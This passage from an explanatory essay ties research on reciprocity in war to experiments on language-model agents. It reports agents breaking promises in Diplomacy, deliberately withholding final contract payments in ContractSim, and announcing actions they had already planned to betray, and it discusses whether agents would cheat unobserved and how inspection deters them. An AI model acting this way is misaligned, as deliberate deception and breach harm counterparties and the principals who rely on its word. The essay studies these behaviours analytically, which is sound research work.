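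Many early violators faced an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond, and Japan used poison gas on China, which had none. Otherwise, violations by the other side usually followed quickly. The IILJ draft estimates an almost five-in-six chance that a side would commit its own first violation within five days of the enemy's. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, since an army might have first mistreated prisoners that week because it had only just captured some.

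The model also predicts that a first breach late in a war will come from the side about to win, because that side has little retaliation left to fear. The evidence did not support this. In nine cases, a side began serious violations after at least a year of war. None of those sides was clearly winning, and in five cases the fighting was roughly even.

### Disobedience that looks like policy

The issue being regulated affected compliance as much as any other factor. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by armistices, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners, and civilians. It was about one level lower for civilians than for chemical and biological weapons. Morrow left out declarations of war because the other side cannot reciprocate.

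Morrow explains the order by asking who can break each rule. A soldier can't use poison gas unless his commanders issue it, but a ship's captain can decide alone to leave enemy sailors in the water, and any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man who is surrendering. The enemy sees the killing but can't see whether anyone ordered it. If the other government ordered it, the injured side needs to change that government's policy. If soldiers disobeyed, it needs the government to discipline them. Retaliation may be the wrong response to disobedience, and the other side may mistake it for a new violation.

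If the rule binds governments, crimes by individual soldiers raise the false alarm rate f in the repeated-game model. Suppose killings of prisoners come to light in 50% of months when the enemy government orders them and in 30% of months when it forbids them. With the payoffs of the manufacturer and the supplier, retaliation can deter a breach only if detection is more than twice as likely as a false alarm, so even unending retaliation would not deter the government from ordering the killings. With poison gas, f is close to zero, so a 50% detection rate would be more than enough.

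Morrow (2016) models the battlefield, military discipline and the contest between states as three games that depend on one another. On the battlefield, soldiers from the two sides meet at random and each decides whether to break the rules. Suppose a soldier does not want to shoot a surrendering enemy. With illustrative values, he gets 0 if he holds his fire and the surrender is genuine, −3 if he holds his fire and it is a trick, and −1 if he shoots in either case. When a share x of surrenders are tricks, holding fire gives him −3x on average, so he shoots once x exceeds one third. Two armies of such soldiers can settle into mutual restraint or mutual killing, depending on what each expects of the other.

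Commanders choose how closely to watch their own soldiers. If watching takes little effort, they can catch enough offenders to deter the rest, but if it takes a lot, they do better to ignore the offences. Even commanders who want to know about offences rely on soldiers who are often reluctant to report their comrades. In dealing with the enemy, each government weighs the disadvantages of breaking a rule against a better chance of winning the next battle. A government's promise has little effect if its soldiers expect the enemy to shoot them when they surrender, or if nobody disciplines the ones who kill prisoners.

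The ranking of issues fits this account, but it rests on only eight issues, which also differ in other ways, such as that civilians usually can't fight back. Other tests gave weaker support. On issues that leave individuals little scope for violations, the two sides' records were closer together across all cases, but the pattern reversed among cases where at least one side had broken the rule. Warring sides also responded to individual crimes at least as strongly as to ordered ones, although the ordered ones were worse, with 58% falling into the two lowest levels of compliance, against 33% of the individual ones. This could be because the victims couldn't tell the two apart, but Morrow suggests another explanation, that they were pressing the enemy to discipline its troops. Clear rules ought to make it easier to decide what deserves a response, but the draft is inconsistent on whether they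 did. Its detailed results show little effect, while its conclusion reports one.

### Gas, prisoners and bombs

Central control makes a breach easy to attribute, but it does not prevent one. When Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, nobody could blame undisciplined soldiers. Germany argued that the treaty banned only projectiles that spread gas. Britain and France responded by releasing gas from cylinders too, and in February 1916 France became the first to fire gas shells, which the treaty explicitly prohibited. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas against Iran's larger army, although both countries had joined the 1925 protocol against chemical weapons. Iran later retaliated on a smaller scale.

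A rule about prisoners can collapse without any government deciding to drop it. In the Pacific war, some Japanese soldiers raised white flags to lure Americans into the open and kill them. American soldiers began to ignore white flags and stopped taking Japanese prisoners.

Policy mattered more once prisoners reached the camps. According to Chilton, about 100,000 soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps during the Second World War, or 4% of those held. More than 3 million Soviet prisoners died, or 57%. Morrow argues that the rates differed because Germany and the Western powers had both ratified the relevant treaties and expected each other to keep them, while the Soviet Union had not ratified them. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the treaties, because Germany was also fighting a war of racial conquest in the east and might have starved Soviet prisoners even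 if the Soviet Union had ratified them.

Inaccurate bombing produces another kind of false alarm. An unguided bomb can miss its target even when the crew and their government both mean to keep the rule, and the people it hits have little reason to believe that it was a mistake. Courts-martial can deter soldiers from killing prisoners, but they can't make bombing more accurate. States also hadn't agreed on which bombing was allowed, because no treaty on aerial bombing has ever come into force. Compliance is still better for bombing than for the treatment of prisoners, but some states that count as compliant, such as Ethiopia and North Korea, had too few aircraft to commit many breaches.

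When one rule collapsed, the others often held. Morrow calls these separations between issues "firewalls". He tested whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue correlated with bad conduct by its enemy on another. Of 28 such correlations, five were statistically significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five were in the opposite direction from what retaliation would produce. The test found no regular pattern of retaliation across issues, though it would miss occasional cases.

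### A contrary finding on civilians

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied the wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no sign that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that had not. This held for democracies, and for wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty. The kind of war mattered more, with states killing more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, and when they had expansive aims.

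This conflicts with Morrow's work less than it first appears to. Valentino and colleagues looked at the intentional killing of civilians, while Morrow scored compliance across many kinds of conduct and found it lowest for the treatment of civilians. Ratification made almost no difference to his raw averages either. Reciprocity should also be weakest for civilians. Killing prisoners puts a soldier's own side at risk when its men try to surrender, but killing civilians usually carries no such risk.

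The two studies still partly disagree. Morrow found that joint ratification improved conduct most on the issues that give individual soldiers the most scope, including the treatment of civilians. If both studies are right, the improvement must have come mainly from better treatment of prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, or from less abuse of civilians short of killing. Neither study can easily show that a treaty causes restraint, because the states that ratify may be the ones that already intended to behave well.

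### Whether retaliation should be lawful

A belligerent reprisal is an act, normally illegal under the laws of war, that one side commits to make the other stop violating those laws. States prohibited reprisals against prisoners in 1929, then extended the ban to the wounded and civilians in enemy hands in 1949, and to civilians in general in a 1977 protocol. But some military powers have refused to ratify the protocol, and others have entered reservations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concedes that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, may not yet forbid reprisals against civilians during the fighting itself. Any lawful reprisal must be a last resort, proportionate, and approved at the highest level of government, and it must end once the enemy complies.

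The main argument for the ban is that reprisals punish people who have done nothing wrong. In the Kupreškić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a state must keep humanitarian rules whether or not its enemy does. A practical argument is that a state which denies its own breach will treat the reprisal as the first offence and retaliate. In 2024 the ICRC called it a fallacy that one side's obligations depend on the other's compliance, and warned of a downward spiral.

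Retaliation can also continue after any purpose it had is gone. On the afternoon of 15 August 1945, after listening to the emperor announce Japan's surrender, officers in Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. They acted under a 1942 law that made air raids on Japan punishable by death. Their leader later testified that the law was meant to deter further raids.

Critics of the ban reply that it removes a deterrent without replacing it, as the United States argued during the negotiations of the 1970s. The lawyer Yoram Dinstein asked whether a state whose civilians suffer atrocities is supposed to turn the other cheek. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* goes further and argues that reciprocity still shapes how states interpret the law, including when they may suspend a rule that the other side has broken.

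The political scientist Bryan Peeler defends a milder version in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025). He uses Robert Keohane's distinction between specific reciprocity, in which each side complies only because the other does, and diffuse reciprocity, a looser expectation that restraint will bring respect or restraint over time. He argues that humanitarian law rejected specific reciprocity but still depends on the diffuse kind. He adds that the worst violations often occur when one side sees the other as unworthy of any mutual restraint.

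Peeler and the ICRC can both be right, because Peeler is describing why states comply and the ICRC is describing what the law requires of them. A state may treat prisoners well in the hope that its enemy will do the same, and still have no right to abuse them even if the enemy mistreats its own. The two positions would conflict if banning reprisals made violations more likely. Morrow's data can't settle whether it does, because they show that violations on one side usually accompany violations on the other, but not whether a given act of retaliation made the enemy stop.

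### What carries over to AI agents

Morrow's data cover human armies, so any lesson for AI agents is an analogy. The difficulty of telling disobedience from policy carries over most directly. A supplier that caught Claude Opus 5.5 inventing its soda price could not have told whether the buyer had ordered the lie, tolerated it or known nothing about it.

The number of lies is weaker evidence of a deliberate policy when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 negotiations a month, and its agents invent a quote by mistake in 5% of them. If the mistakes are independent, a typical month has about 50, and 100 would be strong evidence of a policy. If a shared flaw causes them all, an innocent firm could have none for nineteen months and 1,000 in the twentieth. Two rivals that use the same model might make these mistakes in the same month, and each could take the other's errors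 for deliberate breaches. But one correction can fix every copy, while an army has to train and watch each soldier.

An army can also court-martial a soldier who commits a war crime, which can deter other soldiers and shows the enemy that the crime was not policy. Firms can't count on deterring a model in this way, but they can still show that they did not want the breach, for example by withdrawing the model and compensating the rival. These steps are more convincing than an apology because a firm that had ordered the lies would be less willing to bear the expense. Firms can also log every message their agents send, which should make discipline easier than in an army, but a firm that profits from the lies has a reason not to read the logs.

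A firm's orders to its AI agent may be easier to inspect than a wartime government's orders to its forces. In 1942 Japan announced that it would apply a convention on prisoners that it had not ratified. The United States and its allies couldn't check, because the camps were behind enemy lines, and Japan did not come close to complying. A firm could show its rival its agent's configuration, which consists of the written instructions and the tools the agent may use. An instruction to invent price quotes would be evidence that the deception was the firm's policy. The absence of such an instruction would prove much less, since a firm can choose a model that it knows to be dishonest and tell it only to get the lowest price. The rival would also need proof that the agent ran with the configuration it was shown, a difficulty that arises in verifying autonomous weapons too.

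The record on chemical weapons suggests making individual agents unable to commit the forbidden act on their own. If an agent can mention a rival offer only after a separate system at the firm has released it, a false quote is much more likely to be the firm's own doing. That would reduce false alarms and make retaliation easier to justify. As at Ypres, this safeguard would not stop a firm that had decided to cheat and was prepared for the response.

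Rules that protect outsiders will probably be harder to enforce between rivals. If one state's agent attacks a hospital network, the patients are in much the same position as civilians in the wars Morrow studied, who usually could not retaliate and whose treatment came last in his ranking. An agreement between two states not to attack third parties would therefore need someone else to enforce it.

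## Whether AI agents keep agreements and answer breaches

Armies are a distant comparison for AI agents, but researchers have also tested the agents directly. They let agents make agreements they could break, then recorded which agents broke them and how the other side responded.

An early test used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate freely, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. In 2022 Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Negotiation and Honesty in Artificial Intelligence Methods for the Board Game of Diplomacy*, gave AI agents a way to sign contracts that limited each other's moves. Agents that signed contracts and then broke them exploited simple negotiators, until other agents began to sanction the violators. It was easy to tell whom to sanction, because everyone can see who broke a contract once players reveal their orders.

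### Promises between language models in Diplomacy

Those agents did not negotiate in ordinary language. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play the full game of Diplomacy, sending each other private and public messages before every move. To measure promise-breaking, they followed four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and a second checked them against the orders France gave next. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

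How often the models broke a promise depended heavily on what they had promised. The four models broke 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral and 19% to 49% of promises not to attack. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to join an attack and 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic disadvantage of keeping each promise and broke the ones that would have limited their options.

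Mistakes could produce the same pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by leaving someone alone, but supporting an ally takes a valid order for the right unit at the right time. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders in the benchmark games. The judging was also imprecise. When Duffy and colleagues ran three versions of the judge on 50 messages, the versions agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The highest rates of broken promises therefore probably include mistakes as well as betrayals.

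Most conduct rules are prohibitions, so the neutrality promises resemble them most closely. The models broke these promises least often, but the worst model still broke three in ten of them.

Agreements may also have restrained one of the stronger models. In games without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiation, the gap shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory, though they did not test this directly.

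### A contract that either side can break

ContractSim, from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), is much closer to the manufacturer and its supplier. It simulates a catering deal in two stages. First a customer and a supplier exchange offers in plain English for up to 50 rounds. If they agree, they carry out the contract over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the supplier buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, stock spoils and some orders arrive incomplete. Both sides see every payment and delivery, but only the supplier sees its own stock and costs. They can't talk or renegotiate after signing.

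Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. On average, a supplier doing its best would have had a 90% chance of keeping the contract. None of the contracts included a clause on what should happen if a delivery fell short, although the models could have added one. So even two honest parties would sometimes have faced a breach with no agreed way to treat it as an accident.

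To study conduct separately from bargaining, Sajja and colleagues then gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with simple programs. One program, which they call the "rational conditional complier", earns as much as it can within the contract while its partner complies. Once it observes a breach, it stops paying or delivering for the rest of the contract, which makes it a grim trigger confined to one deal. Breaches it doesn't observe don't affect its behavior.

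A second program always tries to comply, whatever its partner does. A third never pays or never delivers.

The conditional complier can't tell whether a supplier cheated or was unlucky. When one conditional complier bought from another, the supplier fell short by chance in 2.8% of games, and the customer then withheld payment. The main runs all used one random seed, so this figure is a weak guide to how often honest suppliers would go unpaid in general.

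### How often the models broke the contract

The table gives the share of games in which each model broke the contract while its partner, the conditional complier, was still keeping it.

| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the goods, then withheld the final payment. It complied in 83% of its turns, which is consistent with making five of six payments. It ended with an average of 366, compared with 344 for the conditional complier in the same role.

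In theory, a self-interested player that knows which round is the last should behave this way, because the supplier has nothing left to withhold. More surprisingly, Opus 5 kept the whole contract in most games, though it too could have skipped the last payment without penalty. The prompt's only instruction was to maximise payoff, so Opus 5's restraint must have come from something else, perhaps training.

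Sajja and colleagues found that models broke easier contracts (which a careful supplier had a 95% chance of satisfying) about as often as harder ones (55%). Clauses that excused some shortfalls also made little difference.

Claude Opus 5.5 also read the models' reasoning and labeled each first breach. It judged 94% of the customers' breaches to be deliberate, averaged across the three models. Suppliers have a harder job, and the models differed in that role. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 89% of Opus 5's supplier breaches to be deliberate, but only 28% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's. In one game, Opus 5 delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped. Most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's other breaches were planning failures, such as running out of an ingredient. The labels come from a single pass by one model, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches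 as a customer had no usable reasoning to label.

Missing pizzas would look the same to a customer whether Opus 5 or Gemini failed to deliver them. But the right response to Opus 5 would be to make breaches less profitable, while Gemini mostly needed to plan better.

### Why retaliation did not deter them

Replacing the conditional complier with the program that never retaliates barely changed how often the models broke the contract. They broke it in 26% to 87% of games as customers and in 15% to 44% as suppliers. This doesn't show that the models ignore threats, because a model got no information about which program it faced until it had broken the contract, and each game began with a fresh copy of the model that had no memory of earlier games.

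The threat of retaliation was also fairly weak. Against the program that never retaliates, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 64 as a supplier, about 14 more than a program that keeps the contract. Against the conditional complier it earned 55, still about 6 more than the complying program, so retaliation removed some 60% of its advantage. As a customer it kept about three quarters of its advantage, since most of that came from the final payment. These averages also reflect how well each model planned, so they are only a rough measure of the gain from cheating. Still, breaking the contract was profitable even though the conditional complier detected every shortfall and reacted immediately, because the relationship was about to end.

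Adding a few words to the prompt had a much larger effect. In some runs, Sajja and colleagues told the model to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally. In others, they told it that the game was repeated and that a violation might cost it future contracts with the same partner. With these prompts, the models broke the contract in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games. Telling the models to plan ahead made no significant difference, which fits the finding that many breaches were deliberate.

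Sajja and colleagues call the second message an institutional incentive, but no institution backed it and no future contracts followed. The result shows that the models respond to being told about future business, but not how they would respond after losing some.

Who writes the prompt also matters. A firm can apparently make its agent mostly honest by adding one sentence to the prompt. If it wants a dishonest agent, it can leave that sentence out, and its rival won't see the difference until the goods fail to arrive. The firm may be tempted to do this because honesty lowered payoffs. With both messages in the prompt, the models earned much less as suppliers than the complying program did.

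### How the models answered a breach

Reciprocity also depends on victims responding to breaches. When the models played against the program that never pays or never delivers, they breached in return in 89.5% to 100% of the games where they had the chance.

This figure is not very informative for suppliers. All three models scored 100%, but so did the program that always tries to comply, presumably because an unpaid supplier soon can't afford ingredients. The suppliers' losses are more informative. The always-complying program lost 28 on average before it stopped, Opus 5 lost 20, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing because it never started delivering. Opus 5's loss was thus closer to that of the always-complying program, which can't retaliate, than to that of the program that retaliates at once.

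The always-complying customer never stopped paying, so the customer figures do test whether a model responds to a breach. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped paying in nearly every game. Opus 5 stopped in 89.5% of games, and after the first missed delivery it still kept to the contract in 22% of the remaining payment weeks.

Sajja and colleagues deliberately chose an easy, extreme case, a partner that delivers nothing, to see whether the models could recognise exploitation at all. A supplier that delivered nine pizzas out of ten and kept the savings would be a harder case, and we can't infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's quick reactions how it would respond to one.

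Models can also react too strongly to a breach. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after its partner defected once, as in the grim trigger strategy.

### Plans, announcements and acts

ContractSim infers intent from the reasoning a model writes while breaking a contract, whereas *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents write their plans beforehand. Five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan of what it will do and say. The agents then announce their intended actions one after another, and finally each chooses what to do. An agent breaks its word if its action differs from its announcement, and the breach counts as planned if the announcement already differed from the private plan. After each round, the agents see all the others' announcements and actions.

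One of the six games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five players split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10 to the person eating it, while the cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8, whatever the others order, and adds 1.2 to what each of the others pays. Each diner nets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

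GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game when playing with copies of itself. It broke 15.3% in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on the member who works least. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link and 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to accept a loss or everybody suffers. Llama 4 Maverick's rates ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game about avoiding a crowded bar.

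Incentives explain part of this. In one version of Weakest Link, each player earns three times the lowest effort minus twice its own. If everyone has announced an effort of 5 and the others keep their promises, a player earns 5 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping to 4. A model that looks honest there may have had no reason to lie, so its record is weak evidence of how it would act in the Diner's Dilemma, where a player always earns more by lying.

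A count of broken promises doesn't measure harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Its groups still earned almost 3 each, while the GPT-5.2 groups ordered the expensive dish and earned exactly 2.

Where breaches were most common, the agents had usually described more than 90% of them in their private plans beforehand. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches, perhaps because it changed its choice after being told that someone else would volunteer.

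The experiment may somewhat encourage planned lies. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will announce, which suggests that the two could differ. The final prompt then includes a reminder of the agent's plan. Shi and colleagues also note that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

Another experiment by much the same team seems to suggest the opposite. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on one-shot versions of the same six games. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 then reviewed the reasoning behind 20,428 of these breaches. For most models, the reasoning in most breaches showed no sign that the model realised it was breaking a promise.

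The two results are compatible, because the models in the second experiment never made the promises. The prompt stated that the model had announced a certain action, then asked for a decision and a brief reason. A model that treats this statement as background has nothing to plan and little reason to keep the commitment. The experiment measures how much weight a model gives to a commitment someone else made in its name. This still matters to the manufacturer, whose agent has to honour a rule that the two firms agreed without its involvement.

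*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* also separates breaches by who gains. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38% of the time when the profit came at the group's expense. But the available options differ from game to game, so this gap isn't a clean measure of concern for others.

### Honest announcements without cooperation

Some models broke far fewer announcements as the ten rounds went on. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. In a public-goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke fell from nearly 100% to 1% by the ninth round.

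This need not mean that the agents had begun to cooperate. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both started by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but their payoff stayed at 2. They had stopped breaking promises because they no longer promised to order the cheap dish. Similarly, two firms could report perfect compliance with the honest-quotes rule because their agents had stopped quoting rival offers.

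Llama did worse in groups with other models. As the only Llama agent among four copies of GPT-5.2, and announcing first, it averaged 0.82 a round while the others averaged 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 while the others averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. Llama could see after every round that they had lied, yet the gap lasted for all ten rounds. These are no longer the newest models, but a rule between agents from different developers would depend on both agents responding to the breaches they detect.

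### When the other side cannot see the breach

In nearly all these experiments, agents learn of a breach almost immediately. Diplomacy reveals every order, ContractSim shows both sides each payment and delivery, and *When Agents Lie* publishes all actions at the end of the round. In the one-shot games, agents could not retaliate even if they saw a breach. The experiments therefore measure how willing agents are to break an agreement and how they respond to a breach they can see, but not what they do when they expect their own breach to go undetected.

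High rates of visible breaches probably predict how an agent behaves when breaches are hidden better than low rates do. An agent that breaks promises openly is unlikely to become more careful in private, but one that keeps them may be honest or may only fear retaliation, and that fear disappears when nobody can see the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld the final payment in ContractSim, which is a useful stand-in for a hidden breach because the supplier can see that the payment is missing but can do nothing about it.

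ContractSim also comes close to testing whether suppliers conceal breaches. The customer sees that pizzas are missing but doesn't know whether the tomatoes spoiled or the supplier never bought them. But the supplier can't send a message blaming spoilage, and the conditional complier would ignore one anyway. Letting the supplier explain the shortfall to another language model would make this a test of hidden breaches.

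The closest experiment to such a test involves no promise. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2 and play selfishly, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and earn 0.9. But an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could earn 1.2 by raising its own to about 0.35, so each has a reason to deviate.

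Two agents learned to keep their bids low. Larger groups also did when each agent could see every other agent's bid, but they failed to reach the cooperative outcome when they saw only the total. With two bidders, each can subtract its own bid from the total to find the other's. With more, the total shows that someone bid high but not who, so the agents can't tell whom to punish. This fits the theory that signals must help identify the violator.

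The evidence is thin, however. Yao and colleagues mention the result for larger groups only briefly, and their agents in the restricted setting apparently also didn't know how many rivals they had, so hidden bids may not be the only reason they failed to cooperate. The prompt in the two-agent game also explained the benefit of low bids and told the agent to punish a rival that exploited it. Even with that much help, the larger groups did not cooperate when they couldn't see who bid what.

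## How the chance of being caught changes compliance

In most of those experiments, an agent found out about a breach immediately and at no cost. In a real negotiation, somebody usually has to pay to check whether a quote was genuine, and so has to decide how often to check. In the first section's deterrence threshold, p ≥ g/(g + F), the chance of a penalty, p, is fixed, but in an inspection game it depends on an inspector who is trying to guess what the other side will do.

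*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these games to arms control analysis in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### Why both sides have to be unpredictable

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier trade through an online marketplace whose operator enforces the honest-quotes rule. Each month the manufacturer's agent decides whether to invent a quote, and the operator decides whether to inspect that month's negotiation. An inspection costs the operator 1 and uncovers an invented quote with probability d = 0.5. As before, the manufacturer gains 2 from a lie that escapes detection. If the operator catches the lie, the manufacturer gains nothing and pays a penalty of 8. The operator loses 12 in trust from each lie and recovers 10 if it catches the lie. These are the average payoffs, with the operator's first.

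| | Manufacturer is honest | Manufacturer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Operator inspects | −1, 0 | −8, −3 |
| Operator does not inspect | 0, 0 | −12, 2 |

The operator and the manufacturer have no stable pair of fixed choices. If the operator always inspected, the manufacturer would be honest, and the operator would save 1 a month by stopping. The manufacturer would then start lying, which would make inspections worth paying for again. In equilibrium, the operator inspects at random and the manufacturer lies at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

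If the operator inspects with probability x, a lie brings the manufacturer 2(1 − 0.5x) − 8(0.5x), or 2 − 5x, which is zero at x = 0.4. If the manufacturer lies with probability y, an inspection brings the operator 0.5 × 10y − 1, which is zero at y = 0.2. So the operator inspects 40% of the time and the manufacturer lies 20% of the time. Each lie has a 20% chance of being detected, which is the threshold from the first section.

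With an inspection cost of c and a benefit of B from a catch, the general solution is

x = g / (d(g + F)) and y = c / (dB).

The manufacturer's gain and penalty appear only in the formula for inspections. The operator's cost and benefit appear only in the formula for violations.

| Change to the example | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Penalty F rises from 8 to 18 | 20% | 20% |
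| Detection rate d rises from 0.5 to 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Inspection cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Gain g rises from 2 to 4 | 67% | 20% |

A heavier penalty therefore doesn't reduce lying, because the operator responds to the added deterrence by inspecting half as often. Becker's argument for rare detection and heavy punishment still holds in one respect, since the heavier penalty saves money on inspections. Reducing violations requires making inspections cheaper, more accurate or more rewarding for the inspector.

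One way to make catches more rewarding is to give the operator the extra 10 in penalties. A catch is then worth 20 to the operator, and violations fall to 10%. But an operator that collects the fines also has a reason to invent violations, as rivals do when they fine each other.

All of this assumes that inspections can deter lying. If d is below g/(g + F), which is 0.2 here, the manufacturer gains by lying even when the operator inspects every month. With d = 0.15, for example, a lie under constant inspection is still worth 0.5 to the manufacturer. The operator would inspect and the manufacturer would lie every month, and most of the lies would go undetected. A heavier penalty does help then, because inspections are already at their maximum. Raising F to about 11.3 would lower the threshold to 0.15.

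### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

In this equilibrium, the operator's inspections cover their own cost on average, but the operator still loses 2.4 a month because the manufacturer lies in a fifth of the months.

The operator can do much better by committing to an inspection rate first. Suppose it promises to inspect 41% of months at random, and the manufacturer believes it. A lie is then worth 2 − 5(0.41), or −0.05, so the manufacturer is honest every month. The operator's loss drops from 2.4 to 0.41, the cost of the inspections. The manufacturer is no worse off, because it averaged zero before too.

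When the operator commits to inspecting, the lying stops even though the inspection rate hardly changes, because the operator now inspects even if it expects to catch nobody. Without the commitment, it inspects only because it expects to catch somebody, so some lying has to continue.

Michael Maschler introduced this idea, known as inspector leadership, in 1966. Von Stengel (2014) writes in *Recursive Inspection Games* that Maschler was also the first to assume that an inspector prefers compliance even to a breach it catches. The operator has this preference because it still loses 2 on a lie it catches. A contractor that earned a bounty of 10 per catch and lost nothing from the lies would not share it. That contractor would do best to announce an inspection rate of 39%, at which the manufacturer would lie every month and the contractor would make 1.56 a month.

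The operator's promise is hard to believe, however. Once the manufacturer is honest every month, each inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so the operator would rather skip it. The manufacturer can't easily tell whether the operator is skipping inspections. An operator that really inspects 41% of months will still carry out two or fewer inspections in about 7% of years, so a year with few inspections is only weak evidence that the operator has broken its promise.

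The operator can make its promise to inspect more credible by using a public random draw to decide when to do so. Von Stengel describes an inspector that uses a roulette wheel or similar device with a verifiable probability. An online marketplace could use the digits of a public lottery to choose which months it inspects. Nobody could predict the draw, and both firms could check it afterwards. The operator could also pay an outside auditor a fixed annual fee, so that it saves no money by skipping an inspection. A marketplace with thousands of sellers has a further reason to keep its promise, because all of them would learn not to trust it if it didn't.

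Commitment matters less when inspections are cheap. If software cuts the cost of reviewing a month's messages from 1 to 0.01, the violation rate in the equilibrium without commitment falls from 20% to 0.2%. This lower cost may be the main advantage of policing AI agents over policing people, if the messages contain evidence of the breach and the inspector can get them.

False alarms make commitment harder. Suppose an inspection also wrongly reports a lie in 5% of the honest months it covers. Honesty now carries some risk of a penalty, so the inspection rate that deters lying rises from 40% to about 43%. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied announced procedures that can produce false alarms and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected side still complies. But if it always complies, every alarm is false, as in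 Green and Porter's cartel, and the operator has to penalise a firm it knows to be honest. The operator therefore has to commit to the penalty as well as the inspections.

The operator also needs a margin for error. If its inspections find 40% of lies instead of 50%, the required inspection rate is 50%, and the announced rate of 41% is too low to deter anyone.

Some enforcers don't need to commit to a response in advance. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers a game in which the offender acts first and the enforcer chooses its response after observing the offence. An enforcer can't choose its response this way when the breach is hidden.

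### What happens when inspections run out

An operator may prefer a fixed budget, such as three inspections a year. Von Stengel analyses this case, assuming that inspections never miss a violation and that the other side can count the inspections. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to tell one lie during the year, again gaining 2 if it isn't caught and losing 8 if it is. With three inspections spread over twelve months, the operator's best schedule gives the first month a 15.5% chance of inspection, so the manufacturer can still expect a profit of about 0.45 from its lie. If the operator instead decided separately each month whether to inspect, with a probability just above 20%, it would average about 2.4 inspections a year and the lie would bring no profit.

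The quota performs worse despite involving more inspections, because the manufacturer can wait until the operator has used them up. Commitment doesn't fully solve this problem, since in von Stengel's model an inspector that commits to its schedule gets compliance only while some inspections remain. With separate monthly draws, an inspection in May doesn't change the chance of one in June, but the cost varies from year to year.

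Von Stengel's other result is useful for unnoticed breaches. As long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it, the operator can choose the best schedule knowing only how many months and inspections are left. The schedule doesn't depend on how many lies the manufacturer has already got away with, which the operator can't know.

### When a fine makes people less careful

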